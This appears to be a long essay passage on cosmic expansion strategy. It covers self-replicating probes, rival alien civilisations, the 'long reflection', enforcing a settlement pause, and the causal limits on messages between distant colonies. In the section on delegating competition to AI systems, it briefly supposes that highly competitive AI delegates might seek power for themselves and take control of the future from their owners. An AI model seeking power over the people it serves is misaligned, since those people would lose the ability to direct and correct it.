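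These galaxy counts are probably low for the slower probes. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the probes coast, and the expansion of space gradually slows a coasting object relative to the galaxies it passes. A probe launched at half the speed of light therefore reaches only about 4 billion light years. One that stopped now and then to get back up to speed could go about twice as far.

Armstrong and Sandberg say their figures for dust and rocket efficiency are the most vulnerable part of the design. The rocket's starting mass depends exponentially on its efficiency. To stop a 30-gram replicator travelling at half the speed of light, their fission rocket must start at 31 tonnes, or nearly 10,000 tonnes if it is half as efficient. Launching the heavier fleet would still use less than a week of sunlight, so this weakness threatens the design of the probe more than the energy budget.

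Dust is harder to dismiss, because at 99 per cent of light speed a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the force of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to get through grows exponentially with the distance and the density of dangerous grains. Armstrong and Sandberg allow 40 probes per galaxy at that speed, assuming that each can fold up to expose only a square centimetre to the dust. They warn that with ten times as much dust, it would be hard to get beyond the Local Group.

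Their own formula gives a more favorable result than that. With ten times the dust, the farthest galaxies would need nearly 10¹⁵ probes each, which is hopeless, but a galaxy a billion light years away would need only about 13. Probes could then cross the universe in about a dozen stages if they could copy themselves at each stop. That is still too few generations for the selection Hanson described in 1998 to have much effect.

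Other assumptions can't be tested by changing a number. Nobody has built a machine that copies itself from raw rock, let alone one that still works after billions of years in the cold. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that life already copies itself and that people are good at automating what they can do. I don't think this is strong evidence that a 30-gram probe could work, but the energy budget leaves room for a far cruder one.

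A launch that takes so few resources makes it hard to keep everyone at home. A civilisation spread over a few stars could power this one with spare energy, and before long a sect, a criminal group or a persecuted minority within it could do the same. Someone who only wants to escape needs just a few probes, aimed so far away that no pursuer could catch them. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dominant group might respond by stationing "police probes" in most galaxies first, to stop anyone else from settling them. That would spread whatever rules the probes carried across the reachable universe before anyone had much time to examine those rules.

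### If somebody else is already expanding

A treaty to wait can't bind aliens that people on Earth have never detected. The physicist S. Jay Olson modelled such aliens in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015), much as cosmologists model bubbles in a phase transition. In his model, civilisations appear at random places, grow outwards in all directions at a fixed speed and fill the galaxies they reach. Olson had pointed out in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) that one capable probe is enough to start such a bubble, yet the bubbles must be rare to fit what astronomers observe.

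Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, tried to estimate how rare alien civilisations are. They start from the puzzle of why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe. Suppose life must pass *n* "hard steps" to reach our level, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of passing them all within a time *T* then grows as *T* to the power *n*. With six steps, their middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce life at our level. About 95 per cent of stars outlast the Sun, and some last 2,000 times as long, so we would expect most advanced life to appear in the distant future.

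Hanson and colleagues answer that there is a deadline. If expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, anyone who finds it apparently empty must have appeared before it filled. To quantify this, they estimate *n* from the history of life on Earth and assume that our date is typical of the dates at which expanding civilisations begin. They infer that these civilisations expand at high speed because we see no alien regions in the sky, and slow expanders would be visible long before they arrived. The model then implies that such civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and that we could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and the top of that range is about a thousandth of what Ord's limit allows.

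A simple calculation shows what this would do to the cost of waiting. Suppose that rivals surround us at equal distances, that everyone expands at the same speed, and that the fronts would meet after a time *T* if we left today. If we wait for a time *D*, the rivals use it to cross part of the gap, and our final radius shrinks by the fraction *D*/2*T*. Ignoring the stretching of space, the loss of volume is:

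| Delay | No rivals | Meeting in 2 billion years | Meeting in 200 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 0.00018% | 0.00075% | 0.0075% |
| 1 million years | 0.018% | 0.075% | 0.75% |
| 100 million years | 1.8% | 7.3% | 58% |
| 1 billion years | 17% | 58% | everything |

Rivals make the proportion of territory lost to a short delay between 4 and 41 times as large, but they reduce the number of galaxies lost, because we would never have got most of the galaxies that a delay loses in an empty universe. We should weigh the proportion lost, not the number, against safety. Raising the chance of success from 80 to 81 per cent makes up for losing about 1.2 per cent of the territory. Counting only lost territory, that would justify a delay of about 68 million years in an empty universe, 16 million if we meet rivals in 2 billion years, and 1.6 million if we meet them in 200 million years.

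Galaxies lost to rivals also differ from galaxies lost to expansion, because someone still gets to use them. The planters lose much less than the table suggests if the aliens fill their worlds with flourishing lives, but both the planters and the wardens lose more than it suggests if the aliens create suffering on a vast scale. We can't infer from the timing argument which outcome to expect.

### How much a head start is worth

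In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2016) considers a young civilisation that is about to set out when it sees another in the earliest stage of expansion, billions of light years away. Both expand at the same speed, and whichever reaches a galaxy first keeps it.

By the time a latecomer sees a rival expanding at 90 per cent of light speed, the rival's front has already covered 90 per cent of the distance between them. If the rival is first seen 3 billion light years away and both expand at 30 per cent of light speed, Olson's formula gives the latecomer 55 per cent of the territory it would have had without the rival. That share falls to 27 per cent at 60 per cent of light speed, 6 per cent at 90 per cent, and 0.6 per cent at 99 per cent. Above about three-quarters of light speed, faster travel for both leaves the latecomer with less territory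 even in absolute terms, because the extra speed helps the rival more. Olson calls the first mover's advantage "overwhelming" in this sense. Two visible rivals can be worse still, because if they are 3 billion light years away and at right angles in the sky, they surround the latecomer on every side once speeds pass about 76 per cent of light speed.

These losses are large because of a head start of billions of years, so they don't show that a short delay is disastrous. At 99 per cent of light speed, the rival in the example is only 30 million light years away when the latecomer first sees it. Waiting another million years would lose about 3 per cent of the latecomer's remaining territory. At half the speed of light, the rival is still 1.5 billion light years away, and the same wait would lose about 0.05 per cent.

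Surveys could find no sign of aliens even if aliens had already transformed a substantial part of the universe. Olson points out that fast expanders are hard to spot in advance because they follow so closely behind their own light. At 99 per cent of light speed, a civilisation starting a billion light years away would arrive only about 10 million years after its first light did.

Aliens might also be hiding, or leaving few visible traces. Armstrong and Sandberg think that taking over the cosmos discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly. Ord describes how a civilisation could do this by delaying visible activity in each galaxy until its light can no longer escape the region the civilisation will eventually settle. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues, against Hanson and colleagues, that machines could expand without the galaxy-scale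 engineering that we would notice under their model. If so, our failure to see aliens is much weaker evidence of how fast they travel. Hanson and colleagues accept that alien regions might look only subtly different, in which case expansion could be slower and astronomers might find long circular arcs where the regions end.

The estimated meeting time is also uncertain because it depends heavily on one date, our own, and on the assumption that this date is typical. The puzzle about timing would also weaken if nearly all planets around small, long-lived stars turned out to be uninhabitable. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes advanced life must follow a path like Earth's, when many planets seem to be ocean worlds on which most of the usual objections hardly apply. That is a fair reply, but it shows only that such planets might produce advanced life, and the case for a deadline requires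 that many of them do.

Short delays look safe across almost all of this uncertainty. Waiting 10,000 years would lose us as much as 1 per cent of our eventual territory only if a rival's front, travelling near light speed, were already within about 3 million light years, roughly the distance to the Andromeda galaxy.

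## 2020 to 2021: deciding what to aim for before expanding

If a civilisation would lose so little territory by waiting 10,000 years, it could spend that time deciding how to use the territory. Ord and MacAskill both recommend this and call it the long reflection.

In *The Precipice*, Ord divides humanity's future into three phases. Humanity first reaches "existential security", where the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. It then takes its time to work out what it wants, and only afterwards sets about achieving its potential. In a passage that Hanson (2021) quotes in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, Ord says humanity should be confident in the "broad shape" of its aims before each bold action that might be irreversible, such as letting people adopt radically new biological forms, though it need not have answered every moral question.

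MacAskill described this in more detail in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*. He imagines ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable. They would be far more intelligent and knowledgeable than we are, face almost no risk of extinction, and do almost nothing to settle the stars in that time. Other proposed lengths range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to a million years, a figure MacAskill has also suggested.

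His main reason is the record of past moral thinkers. Aristotle defended slavery, and Kant, an early advocate of democracy, thought women had no place in civil society. We probably make similar mistakes, and settlers would carry them to other stars. *For A Deep Reflection* adds that some of the best uses of the universe may be so strange that nobody would choose them without careful thought. The planters, for example, might never think of creating unfamiliar digital minds capable of great joy.

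MacAskill also hopes that people who disagree about the best future can agree to reflect on it. The planters and the wardens could both agree to this without conceding anything about how many worlds to fill.

### Debating within light-hours

Neptune's orbit is a little over eight light-hours across, so people on opposite sides of it could exchange a question and an answer in about 17 hours, or more than five million times in 10,000 years. Once the planters and the wardens are 2,000 light years apart, they can complete only two exchanges in that time. If a serious public debate takes ten years, a civilisation within Neptune's orbit could change its mind a thousand times in 10,000 years, and light delay would hardly slow it down.

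Staying close also helps the groups verify and enforce their agreements. Inspectors can visit, the groups learn of a breach within hours, and they can amend a flawed clause while they still have reason to listen to each other.

The reflection might take far less than 10,000 years. Felix Stocker, a critic of the idea, considers in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* whether computers could finish it in days. He cites an estimate that a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² operations per second. At Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁷ operations per second for each brain, simulating ten billion people for 10,000 years would take 3 × 10³⁸ operations, which such a computer could perform in less than a thousandth of a second. A real debate would take longer because each reply can begin only after the argument it answers.

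Distance also matters more to faster minds. To people thinking 1,000 times as fast as we do, a message crossing eight light-hours would seem to take almost a year, so the participants in a quick reflection would have to be much closer together than the planets are.

Stocker doubts that speed solves the problem, because people would still have to build the computer and might make irreversible mistakes in the process. He also doubts that moral philosophy is mostly computation. Great works of philosophy came out of particular times and pressures, and he thinks philosophers might do worse without those conditions.

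### Reflecting without falling behind

A group that stops to think may fall behind one that doesn't. Paul Christiano, a researcher on making AI systems do what their users intend, looks for a way to avoid this in *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021). He uses "deliberation" to mean working out what we want, learning from each other and resolving disagreements, and "competition" to mean activities such as making money, building infrastructure, campaigning and fighting wars. Competition favours the habits and ideologies that help people win, which may not be those they would choose on reflection.

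One solution is to pause competition until deliberation has finished. The pause would have to cover economic growth as well as war, because growth can also give one side an advantage later. Christiano thinks such a pause is too much to rely on. He suggests letting groups continue to compete while preventing the results from influencing what they decide they want.

The planters could do this by delegating to AI systems, which would earn money, defend them and gather resources while the planters talked and changed at a comfortable pace. Once the planters knew what they wanted, they would tell the systems how to use the resources. This is close to the version of Shulman's strategy in which senders join the race before choosing their final aim.

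Delegating the competition works only if the delegates compete as well as anyone else's, protect their owners from the contest and obey them when it ends. If the most competitive systems available tend to seek power for themselves, using them means losing control of the future to them. If a group's principles rule out the best delegates, it falls behind, just as it would if its principles slowed its probes.

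Delegation suits space travel well because instructions sent at light speed can overtake the probes. Suppose probes leave at 99 per cent of light speed and their owners reflect at home for 10,000 years before sending instructions. The message overtakes the probes a million years after launch, when they are less than halfway to the Andromeda galaxy. Probes bound for Andromeda or anywhere farther would therefore have their instructions before they arrived, and those bound for places within the Milky Way would wait less than 10,000 years after arriving. The owners would lose almost no territory by deciding late, provided that the probes followed their instructions and could detect a forged message.

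Even if they delegate, the groups still have to settle how to treat each other while they deliberate, and Christiano thinks this would take several agreements. Talking is part of deliberation, but it also gives the planters opportunities to manipulate the wardens. Each side may then rush to become more intelligent to avoid being outwitted. They could agree early not to race and to ban some forms of persuasion, or they could deliberate separately for a long time. But either side might become hostile while they were apart. Christiano suggests that they could share detailed records of their histories when they met again, though he expects the whole process to be messy.

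The balance of power is another difficulty. Suppose each of two groups has an even chance of getting 90 per cent of the stars, with the rest going to the other. If the value of a share rises with its square root, the gamble is worth 0.63 to each group and a guaranteed half is worth 0.71. Both therefore have reason to agree to an equal split before they know who will win, but the winner will have no such reason afterwards. Christiano proposes that groups short of time could sign a minimal agreement not to look at the outcome until they have negotiated a better one. They could also promise to divide everything later according to an accurate prediction of what they would have agreed to before they knew the outcome. A group that values every star equally gains nothing from an even split in this example, so the planters might need some other reason to sign.

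Decoupling also removes a check on bad reasoning. Ordinarily, a community that reasons badly tends to lose influence to one that reasons better, but if everyone's resources are secure, it can go on reasoning badly and still direct a large part of the universe. In the comments on the essay, Christiano and Wei Dai debated how serious this is, which depends on whether a few groups or nearly all of them would go wrong without competition. Christiano saw little evidence for widespread, permanent decline. He also suggested keeping safer kinds of competition, such as countries trying to be the best place to live.

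### Who would enforce the pause

Hanson objects that the long reflection would require something that deserved the name "world government". Many small, ordinary social choices influence one another, and within a few decades they add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take far more control than preventing a few specific dangers, such as nuclear war or pandemics.

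He adds that such a government might never give up its power. People who grew up in a static world of moral debate could come to think it was the right kind of world. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. The wardens might be that group, since a permanent pause would leave the stars wild, which is roughly what they wanted.

Ord also worries that a politically uniform world state could increase existential risk by leading to global totalitarianism or locking in bad values. He guesses that the bare minimum of binding international constraints would work better, but his guess covers only the constraints needed for safety, not how much control is needed to keep people reflecting.

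A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion of the critique, proposes a narrower rule under which people could make many changes that are very hard to reverse, as long as a core of truth-seeking survived and nobody did anything irreversible even in principle. Another reply points out that the "in principle" condition would rule out little, because almost anything short of extinction might be reversible with enough effort and coordination.

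The line is easier to draw for settlement, because inspectors can look for a launch, and nobody can catch a probe that already flies as fast as technology allows. A ban on leaving would let languages, laws and religions change freely, so much of Hanson's complaint about freezing society would not apply. But somebody would have to inspect every possible launch site for thousands of years, and that inspector might still refuse to step down.

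Stocker argues that the proposal also gets its steps in the wrong order. Ending the danger of nuclear war might take a global government or a single dominant power, and ending other dangers might require changing human nature. Those are the kinds of decisions that the proposal says people should make after reflecting. This seems a fair criticism of any neat sequence of phases. It is less damaging if the early steps are as reversible as possible, but the more powerful an emergency government is, the harder it will be to dissolve.

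Hanson's critics reply that the alternatives may be worse, since without a reflection humanity might destroy itself or let economic pressure reshape its values. Hanson says in the discussion that he would prefer one of these alternatives, an unconstrained "Age of Em" (his name for an economy run by copies of human brains), to an eternal reflection. The dispute is partly about values, because Hanson minds much less than Ord does if our descendants stop sharing our values.

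### Agreement, error and knowing when to stop

The debate might also end without agreement. Stocker draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that some genuine goods are incompatible. Athens and Sparta each achieved things that the other's way of life ruled out, and more argument wouldn't have combined them. But the reflection could be useful even if thoughtful people don't tend to converge. The planters and the wardens might find the flaw in their treaty, drop claims that rest on factual mistakes and learn which parts of the other's plan they can tolerate.

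People might also agree on something false. Philosophers who owe their peace and leisure to a particular regime may defend it, as Aristotle defended the slavery on which his society depended. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that lack of time isn't humanity's main problem, because people can reason badly however long they think. If so, a period of reflection should begin by improving how people reason and check each other.

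Nobody has a good test for when the reflection is finished. The loss from delay is too small to help much in deciding, because another century puts only about one part in 55 million of the reachable universe out of reach. Anyone who thinks another century of thought would improve the future by more than that has a reason to continue, and could still have that reason when the century ends. The astronomical stakes that justify starting the reflection could therefore justify extending it for a very long time.

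A fixed end date would prevent this, but groups would then prepare to race as the date approached. Ord's standard is better because it applies to one action at a time, so humanity could allow a single well-understood settlement while still arguing about the rest. Somebody would still have to decide when confidence is high enough, and the wardens will want more confidence than the planters do before anyone sends a probe.

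### Staying united by staying home

In the Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on Grabby Aliens and When Humanity Will Meet Them* (2022), Hanson makes a related argument that a civilisation might choose never to leave its solar system. Over the past century, he says, the world's elites have begun to discuss major problems together and act on what they decide. People like this coordination, partly because it gives them some control over how their descendants might change. It can continue across a solar system, which is small enough for the majority to crush any part that breaks the rules.

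Interstellar colonies would end that control. Their inhabitants could become beings who violate our norms, and could eventually return to fight for the Solar System. Hanson thinks our descendants' biggest choice will probably be whether to allow such colonies. *A Brief Chat on World Government* starts from the same worry about light speed and recommends forbidding settlement until a world government exists. Hanson fears that a government able to enforce such a ban would see little reason to lift it.

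He has become more worried about this. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, he called a permanent ban "not a terribly likely scenario", though perhaps as likely as the death of all life on Earth. In the later *Our Likely Future Filter*, he called a stable, restrictive world government the biggest obstacle to reaching the stars. He argues that such a government would only need to maintain its existing powers once innovation has ended.

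The ban would have to last as long as Earth supports advanced life, which may be another half billion years. Hanson accepts that civilisations may rise and fall during that time, but expects each new one to drift towards world government. If one fell every 5,000 years, there would be 100,000 gaps in control. If each gap had a one in 10,000 chance of producing a successful expedition, the chance that nobody ever left would be about one in 20,000. A ruined civilisation may not be able to build starships, so the true chance per gap could be much lower. Still, a ban that lasts a million years is far more plausible than one that lasts until life ends, and in an empty universe a delay of that length would lose very little territory.

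This partly reassures the planters, but a successful long reflection would make a permanent ban easier. After 10,000 years of stopping all departures, a government would have the inspectors, experience and public support to continue.

### A 10,000-year pause, with and without a defector

Suppose that every group stays in the Solar System for 10,000 years, and that expanding immediately would have led to a future worth 0.5 on the scale used earlier. If the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million each year, the total risk over the pause is about 1 per cent. Suppose also that the pause has a 5 per cent chance of never ending, and that a permanent pause is worth nothing. The pause is then worthwhile if it raises the value of the future that follows to more than about 0.53. The galaxies that become unreachable during the pause change that threshold only in the sixth decimal place.

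A planter who expects reflection to raise the value to 0.8 should accept the pause even if it has a one in three chance of becoming permanent. Someone who expects little from moral debate should refuse the pause even if that risk is much smaller. Some commenters also point out that staying in one place exposes everyone to the same local disasters, so the comparison should include any safety that early settlement would provide.

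Suppose one group leaves on the first day while everyone else waits. Unlike aliens from another galaxy, who would leave us the region around our own, this defector starts from the same place as everyone else. If all probes travel at the same speed and the defector sends enough of them, it will reach everything outside the Solar System first, and those who waited could lose almost all the territory they were deciding how to use.

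The others could catch a defector if they later developed faster probes. If the defector travels at half the speed of light and the others later follow at 80 per cent, they overtake it about 13,000 light years away, well within the Milky Way. A defector therefore gains most by leaving at technological maturity, when nobody can improve on its probes. MacAskill places the reflection after enormous technological progress, so it might begin just when defecting is most advantageous. Freezing technology earlier would not help, because the others would then have no faster probes to send.

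Stocker argues that fear of defection could make the pause collapse at once. If one group thinks another will leave, it has less reason to wait, which makes every group more likely to leave. But the pause can be stable if groups trust each other enough. Suppose a group expects 0.45 from its share of a well-considered future, 0.3 from leaving first and nothing if someone else leaves first. It should wait if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the others will. Maintaining the pause among many groups is still hard. If 1,000 groups are able to launch, a 90 per cent chance that none leaves in 10,000 years requires each to have only about a one in a million chance of leaving in any century.

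The other groups could also respond to a breach. A launch towards every reachable galaxy would use hours of the Sun's output and would be hard to hide. A small group might secretly send probes to 1,000 galaxies, but those probes would have to stop and build before going further. If the other groups launched within a year, their probes could fly directly to nearly all the other galaxies and arrive first.

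That response would turn the pause into a scramble unless the groups had prepared for it. To prepare, they could keep a joint fleet ready, with orders to hold territory and build nothing permanent until instructions arrived from home. Reflection could then continue, and one defector would gain only a small part of the universe. But someone would have to control the fleet for 10,000 years, and could use it to claim almost everything at any time. The planters and the wardens would each need to trust that controller more than they trusted the other group.

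## 2022: how many messages distant settlements can exchange

A fleet that holds territory and waits for orders is useful only while orders can reach it. Its controllers would also want to hear what it has found, ask questions and change the orders, but the expansion of the universe limits how many times they can do so. In *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), S. Jay Olson calculates this limit for a civilisation that spreads from a single home galaxy.

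### Counting the replies

Light leaving now can cover a comoving distance of *R*ₘₐₓ, the 16.5 billion light years derived earlier. Flights and messages both draw on this distance as though it were a budget. If settlers travel at a fraction *v* of light speed to a galaxy at comoving distance *R*, light could cover *R*/*v* in the time they take, so the flight uses up that much of the budget. Each message between the new colony and home then uses up another *R*. The greatest distance that allows *n* messages, one after another, once the settlers have arrived is therefore given by

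*R*ₙ/*v* + *nR*ₙ = *R*ₘₐₓ, or *R*ₙ = *R*ₘₐₓ / (1/*v* + *n*)

When *n* is 0, the settlers arrive but people at home never hear from them. When *n* is 1, the settlers can report home, and when *n* is 2, people at home can reply. Because *n* counts turns in a conversation, it doesn't limit the length of a turn, so a single message could contain a whole library.

The formula assumes that the settlers keep a constant speed relative to the galaxies they pass, so they can't just coast. Short stops to regain speed hardly matter, because pausing for 10,000 years after every million light years lowers a near-light ship's average speed by about 1 per cent.

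| Messages after founding (*n*) | *R*ₙ, *v* near 1 (billion light years) | Share of territory | *R*ₙ, *v* = 0.5 (billion light years) | Share of territory | Share of what light can reach, *v* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5 | 100% | 8.25 | 100% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 8.25 | 12.5% | 5.5 | 30% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 5.5 | 3.7% | 4.1 | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.075% | 1.4 | 0.46% | 0.058% |

"Territory" here means everything the civilisation can settle at its own speed. If it expands at near light speed, settlements in only an eighth of its territory can ever report home, and those in 1/27 of it can also get an answer. On Ord's estimate of 17.5 billion reachable galaxies, settlements in about 2.2 billion could report home, those in 650 million could also get an answer, and those in 13 million could exchange ten messages with home.

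Olson finds that most of a civilisation's final volume will be unable to signal home if its expansion speed, *v*, is more than 0.26 times the speed of light. The share that can signal home is 1/(1 + *v*)³, with *v* as a fraction of the speed of light, and this falls below a half when *v* exceeds the cube root of 2 minus 1. The threshold for sending a signal home and receiving an answer is 0.13.

The table shows that a civilisation can stay in touch with more of itself by expanding quickly than by expanding slowly. At half the speed of light, a larger share of the colonies can report home, but those colonies occupy less than a third of the volume that can report when the settlers travel near light speed. Slow travel only keeps the civilisation from settling places it can't hear from. A fast civilisation could also avoid those places, and still settle more galaxies, by stopping at 8.25 billion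 light years.

### What survives beyond each limit

Suppose the planters stay in the Milky Way while the wardens fly away at almost the speed of light. If the wardens settle less than 5.5 billion light years away, they can report a problem and the planters can propose a remedy. This lets them revise the treaty, though near that limit the proposal arrives too late to be of much use. If a new agreement takes ten messages to negotiate, the planters can make it only with a colony within 1.5 billion light years.

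At distances between 5.5 and 8.25 billion light years, the planters can receive the wardens' first report but can't respond in time, so they may learn that the wardens have broken the treaty and be unable to object.

If the wardens settle more than 8.25 billion light years away, the planters will never receive anything they send after arriving, but the wardens can still receive messages from the planters for a while. At 12 billion light years, messages that leave the Milky Way during roughly the next 5 billion years will reach the wardens. The planters could use that time to send a correction to the treaty's clause on suffering, but they would never find out whether anybody read it.

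Verification also weakens gradually within the limit. Ord describes how a galaxy looks to an observer as it passes out of contact. Events there appear to slow down, the light becomes dimmer and redder, and the observer's view approaches a certain date without ever reaching it. For a colony founded 8 billion light years away by settlers travelling near the speed of light, that date is about a billion years after the founding. Those who sent the settlers could never see a breach that happened after that date, however long they watched.

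Settlements can enforce a treaty over a shorter distance than they can exchange messages, because fleets travel more slowly than messages. If the wardens break the treaty on arrival, their flight uses up *R*/*v* of the budget, news of the breach uses up *R*, and the fleet sent in response uses up another *R*/*v*. At half the speed of light, a fleet can answer a breach only within 3.3 billion light years, compared with 4.1 billion for a message, so fleets cover about half the volume that messages do.

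Colonies that can't communicate with the Milky Way can still communicate with one another. Two neighbouring colonies 16 billion light years from here and 10 million light years apart, founded at about the same time by settlers travelling near the speed of light, could exchange around 50 messages. Each colony could monitor its neighbours and pass on complaints, so colonies might still enforce a treaty locally long after losing contact with the people who wrote it. But they could not all share a single amended text, because news of an amendment made at one end of the civilisation might never reach the other.

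### A conversation with NGC 300

These limits look much less severe for nearby galaxies. NGC 300 is about 6 million light years away, just outside the Local Group. Dividing 16.5 billion by 6 million and subtracting 1/*v* for the flight gives about 2,750 messages, or nearly 1,400 questions with answers. Travelling there at half the speed of light instead of near the speed of light reduces the total by one message.

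Each message takes longer than the last. The first question and answer take about 12 million years. About half of all the messages can cross within the next 12 billion years, and the other half are spread over more than 100 billion years. When only two crossings remain, the next message takes 12 billion years, because by that stage the number of crossings left halves only when distances double. The final message would arrive in the infinite future.

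The number of messages is inversely proportional to distance. A colony in the Virgo cluster, 50 million light years away, could exchange about 330 messages with home, and one in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, roughly 250 million light years away, about 65. That is plenty for occasional amendments to a treaty but not much for anything that resembles government, since even a parliament shared with the Virgo colony could debate only about 165 motions before contact ended.

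### Galaxies that stay together

Gravity holds the Milky Way and the rest of the Local Group together, so settlements within the group face no such limit. A message takes up to about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way and about 2.5 million to reach Andromeda, but another can always follow. If a civilisation lasts for a trillion years on the light of red dwarfs, settlements on opposite sides of the Milky Way could exchange five million questions, each with an answer.

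Contact may even become easier. Ord expects Andromeda and the Milky Way to have merged within about 150 billion years, by which time other groups will be out of reach, and the remaining dwarf galaxies to have joined them by about 450 billion years from now. A civilisation that cared more about contact than territory could also move to a bigger gravitationally bound system, such as the Virgo cluster, which has around 1,000 galaxies, or a cluster with even more. Replies would take longer there, because clusters can be 20 million light years across, so a question and answer could take 40 million years.

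The alternative is to finish talking before anyone leaves for other galaxies. The table shows how long 100 questions and answers would take at various distances, and how much reachable volume a civilisation would lose by waiting that long.

| Distance between the parties | Time for 100 exchanges | Reachable volume lost |
|---|---|---|
| Across Neptune's orbit | 10 weeks | less than one part in 10 billion |
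| 2,000 light years (planters and wardens) | 400,000 years | 0.007% |
| 100,000 light years (across the Milky Way) | 20 million years | 0.36% |
| 2.5 million light years (to Andromeda) | 500 million years | 9% |
| 6 million light years (to NGC 300) | 1.25 billion years | 20% |

A civilisation could therefore settle the whole Milky Way, hold 100 rounds of negotiation across its full width, and still reach more than 99.6 per cent of the volume it could have reached by leaving at once. If the future would otherwise be worth 0.5 on the scale used earlier, the talks would make up for the lost galaxies by raising its value to 0.502. The loss is greater if aliens are already expanding towards us. In the simple model used earlier, a delay of 20 million years would lose about 1.5 per cent of the territory if the fronts would otherwise meet in 2 billion years, and 14 per cent if they would otherwise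 meet in 200 million.

Enforcing the wait is probably a bigger problem than losing galaxies. Every group around 100 billion or more stars would have to refrain from leaving the galaxy for 20 million years. An observer on the far side of the Milky Way might learn of a launch 100,000 years after it happened, and could not catch a probe already flying near light speed. A pause in the Solar System would be far easier to police, and 100 exchanges there would take less time than most court cases. There is still a reason to negotiate across a galaxy, because some disagreements appear only after people have spread out, as when the planters discovered the flaw in their treaty long after they had left.

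Waiting to consult Andromeda is much harder to justify. It would add only one other large galaxy's worth of people, and 100 exchanges with them would mean losing about one in eleven reachable galaxies.

Settlements within a galaxy can still agree on a treaty, revise it, verify compliance and enforce it, though not equally well. Agreeing and revising each take a few exchanges of messages, or hundreds of thousands of years across the Milky Way, which is a short time on cosmic scales. Verifying works as long as evidence from 100,000 years ago is good enough. Enforcement is the weakest of the four, because a group that breaks the treaty 100,000 light years away has at least 200,000 years to prepare before a fleet can arrive in response.

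### How long a delay feels

How a 4,000-year wait for the wardens' answer affects coordination depends on how much thinking each side does in the meantime. If a group thinks *s* times as fast as people do today, and its clocks run slow by a factor of *γ* compared with clocks elsewhere in the galaxy, it experiences a delay of *T* years as *T* × *s*/*γ* years.

If the planters became digital minds that thought 1,000 times as fast as we do, the 4,000 years between asking a question and reading the answer would feel like four million. That is enough time for 400,000 ten-year debates, and they would probably forget what the question meant before the answer arrived.

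Relativistic time dilation could make the delay feel shorter. Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, propose moving an entire civilisation to a place where clocks run slowly. A single traveller who flies close to light speed ages less than the people at home and returns to find them long dead, but this doesn't happen if everyone lives on the fast ships.

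Their most modest scheme uses Sagittarius A\*, the black hole of 4.3 million solar masses at the centre of the Milky Way. Light itself can circle a non-rotating black hole at a distance called the photon radius, and a vessel just outside it moves so fast that its clocks slow by a factor of

*Γ* = √(*r* / (*r* − *r*ₚₕ))

where *r* is the radius of its orbit and *r*ₚₕ is the photon radius. The vessel is in free fall, so its passengers don't feel the enormous acceleration they would feel if they hovered there. They do feel tides, because gravity pulls differently on different parts of their bodies. Reiss and Feng allow a difference of one metre per second squared across two metres, which limits *Γ* to about 100. To achieve that, the vessel must stay about 2,000 kilometres outside a photon radius of 19 million kilometres. The orbit is unstable, and pushing against the surrounding plasma would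 take between roughly five and five million times humanity's present power use for a vessel with a cross-section of 1,000 square metres.

Their more ambitious scheme reaches a factor of 10,000 with ships that never go near the black hole. Each ship accelerates for about ten years at close to Earth's gravity, then brakes for another ten, covering some 20,000 light years in that time. The ships follow a timetable so that several meet at each stop and people can change between them. Someone could cross the Milky Way in about a century of their own life. The factor of 10,000 applies only at top speed, and averaged over a whole trip, delays shrink about a thousandfold. A civilisation could keep the full factor permanently by arranging at least 790,000 black holes in a ring that bends the ships' paths into a loop. Reiss and Feng estimate that moving the black holes into position would take about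 two million years.

For the planters and the wardens, slowing clocks by a factor of 100 would turn a 4,000-year exchange into 40 years, or four debates, but only if both groups slow down. If only the planters move to the black hole, they wait 40 years for an answer from wardens who have had 4,000 years to change their minds, so the wardens seem more erratic to them than before.

It would also leave the slow side vulnerable. Reiss and Feng note that passengers on a ship approaching Earth at a time dilation factor of 10,000 would see our whole civilisation develop in less than a year. An enemy could arise before they had time to discuss it, and a 100-kilogram object left in their path would strike with about as much energy as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. A treaty partner should want slow clocks if it mainly wants to remain the same party that signed, but fast ones if it needs to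 verify compliance and respond to breaches.

Digital minds could shorten the wait much more easily, by running slowly or switching themselves off between letters. They might run slowly anyway, because that is the most efficient way to compute in the cold universe that Ord describes. An exchange across a galaxy might therefore eventually feel brief to everyone in it. None of these methods lets the Milky Way and NGC 300 exchange even one more message, because the expansion of the universe doesn't depend on how fast anyone thinks.

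### Plans that don't have to wait for messages

Joint plans differ in how much conversation they need, from very little to so much that they fail without it. Computer scientists face a small version of this problem when machines in different places share a task and messages between them arrive late or not at all. Joseph Hellerstein (2026), of the University of California, Berkeley and Amazon Web Services, gives a test for which tasks require coordination. He writes only about computer systems, and the application to settlements below is not his.

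Hellerstein starts with a specification, which lists the results a system may publicly announce after any history of events. He also requires an order on those results, so that one can be a more detailed version of another. A specification is "future-monotone" if, for every result a machine may announce now, every possible continuation of events allows a result that adds to it without contradicting it. His Coordination Criterion is the theorem that a specification can work without coordination if and only if it is future-monotone. "Coordination" here means having to rule out a future that the specification would otherwise permit, usually by waiting to hear from others before acting.

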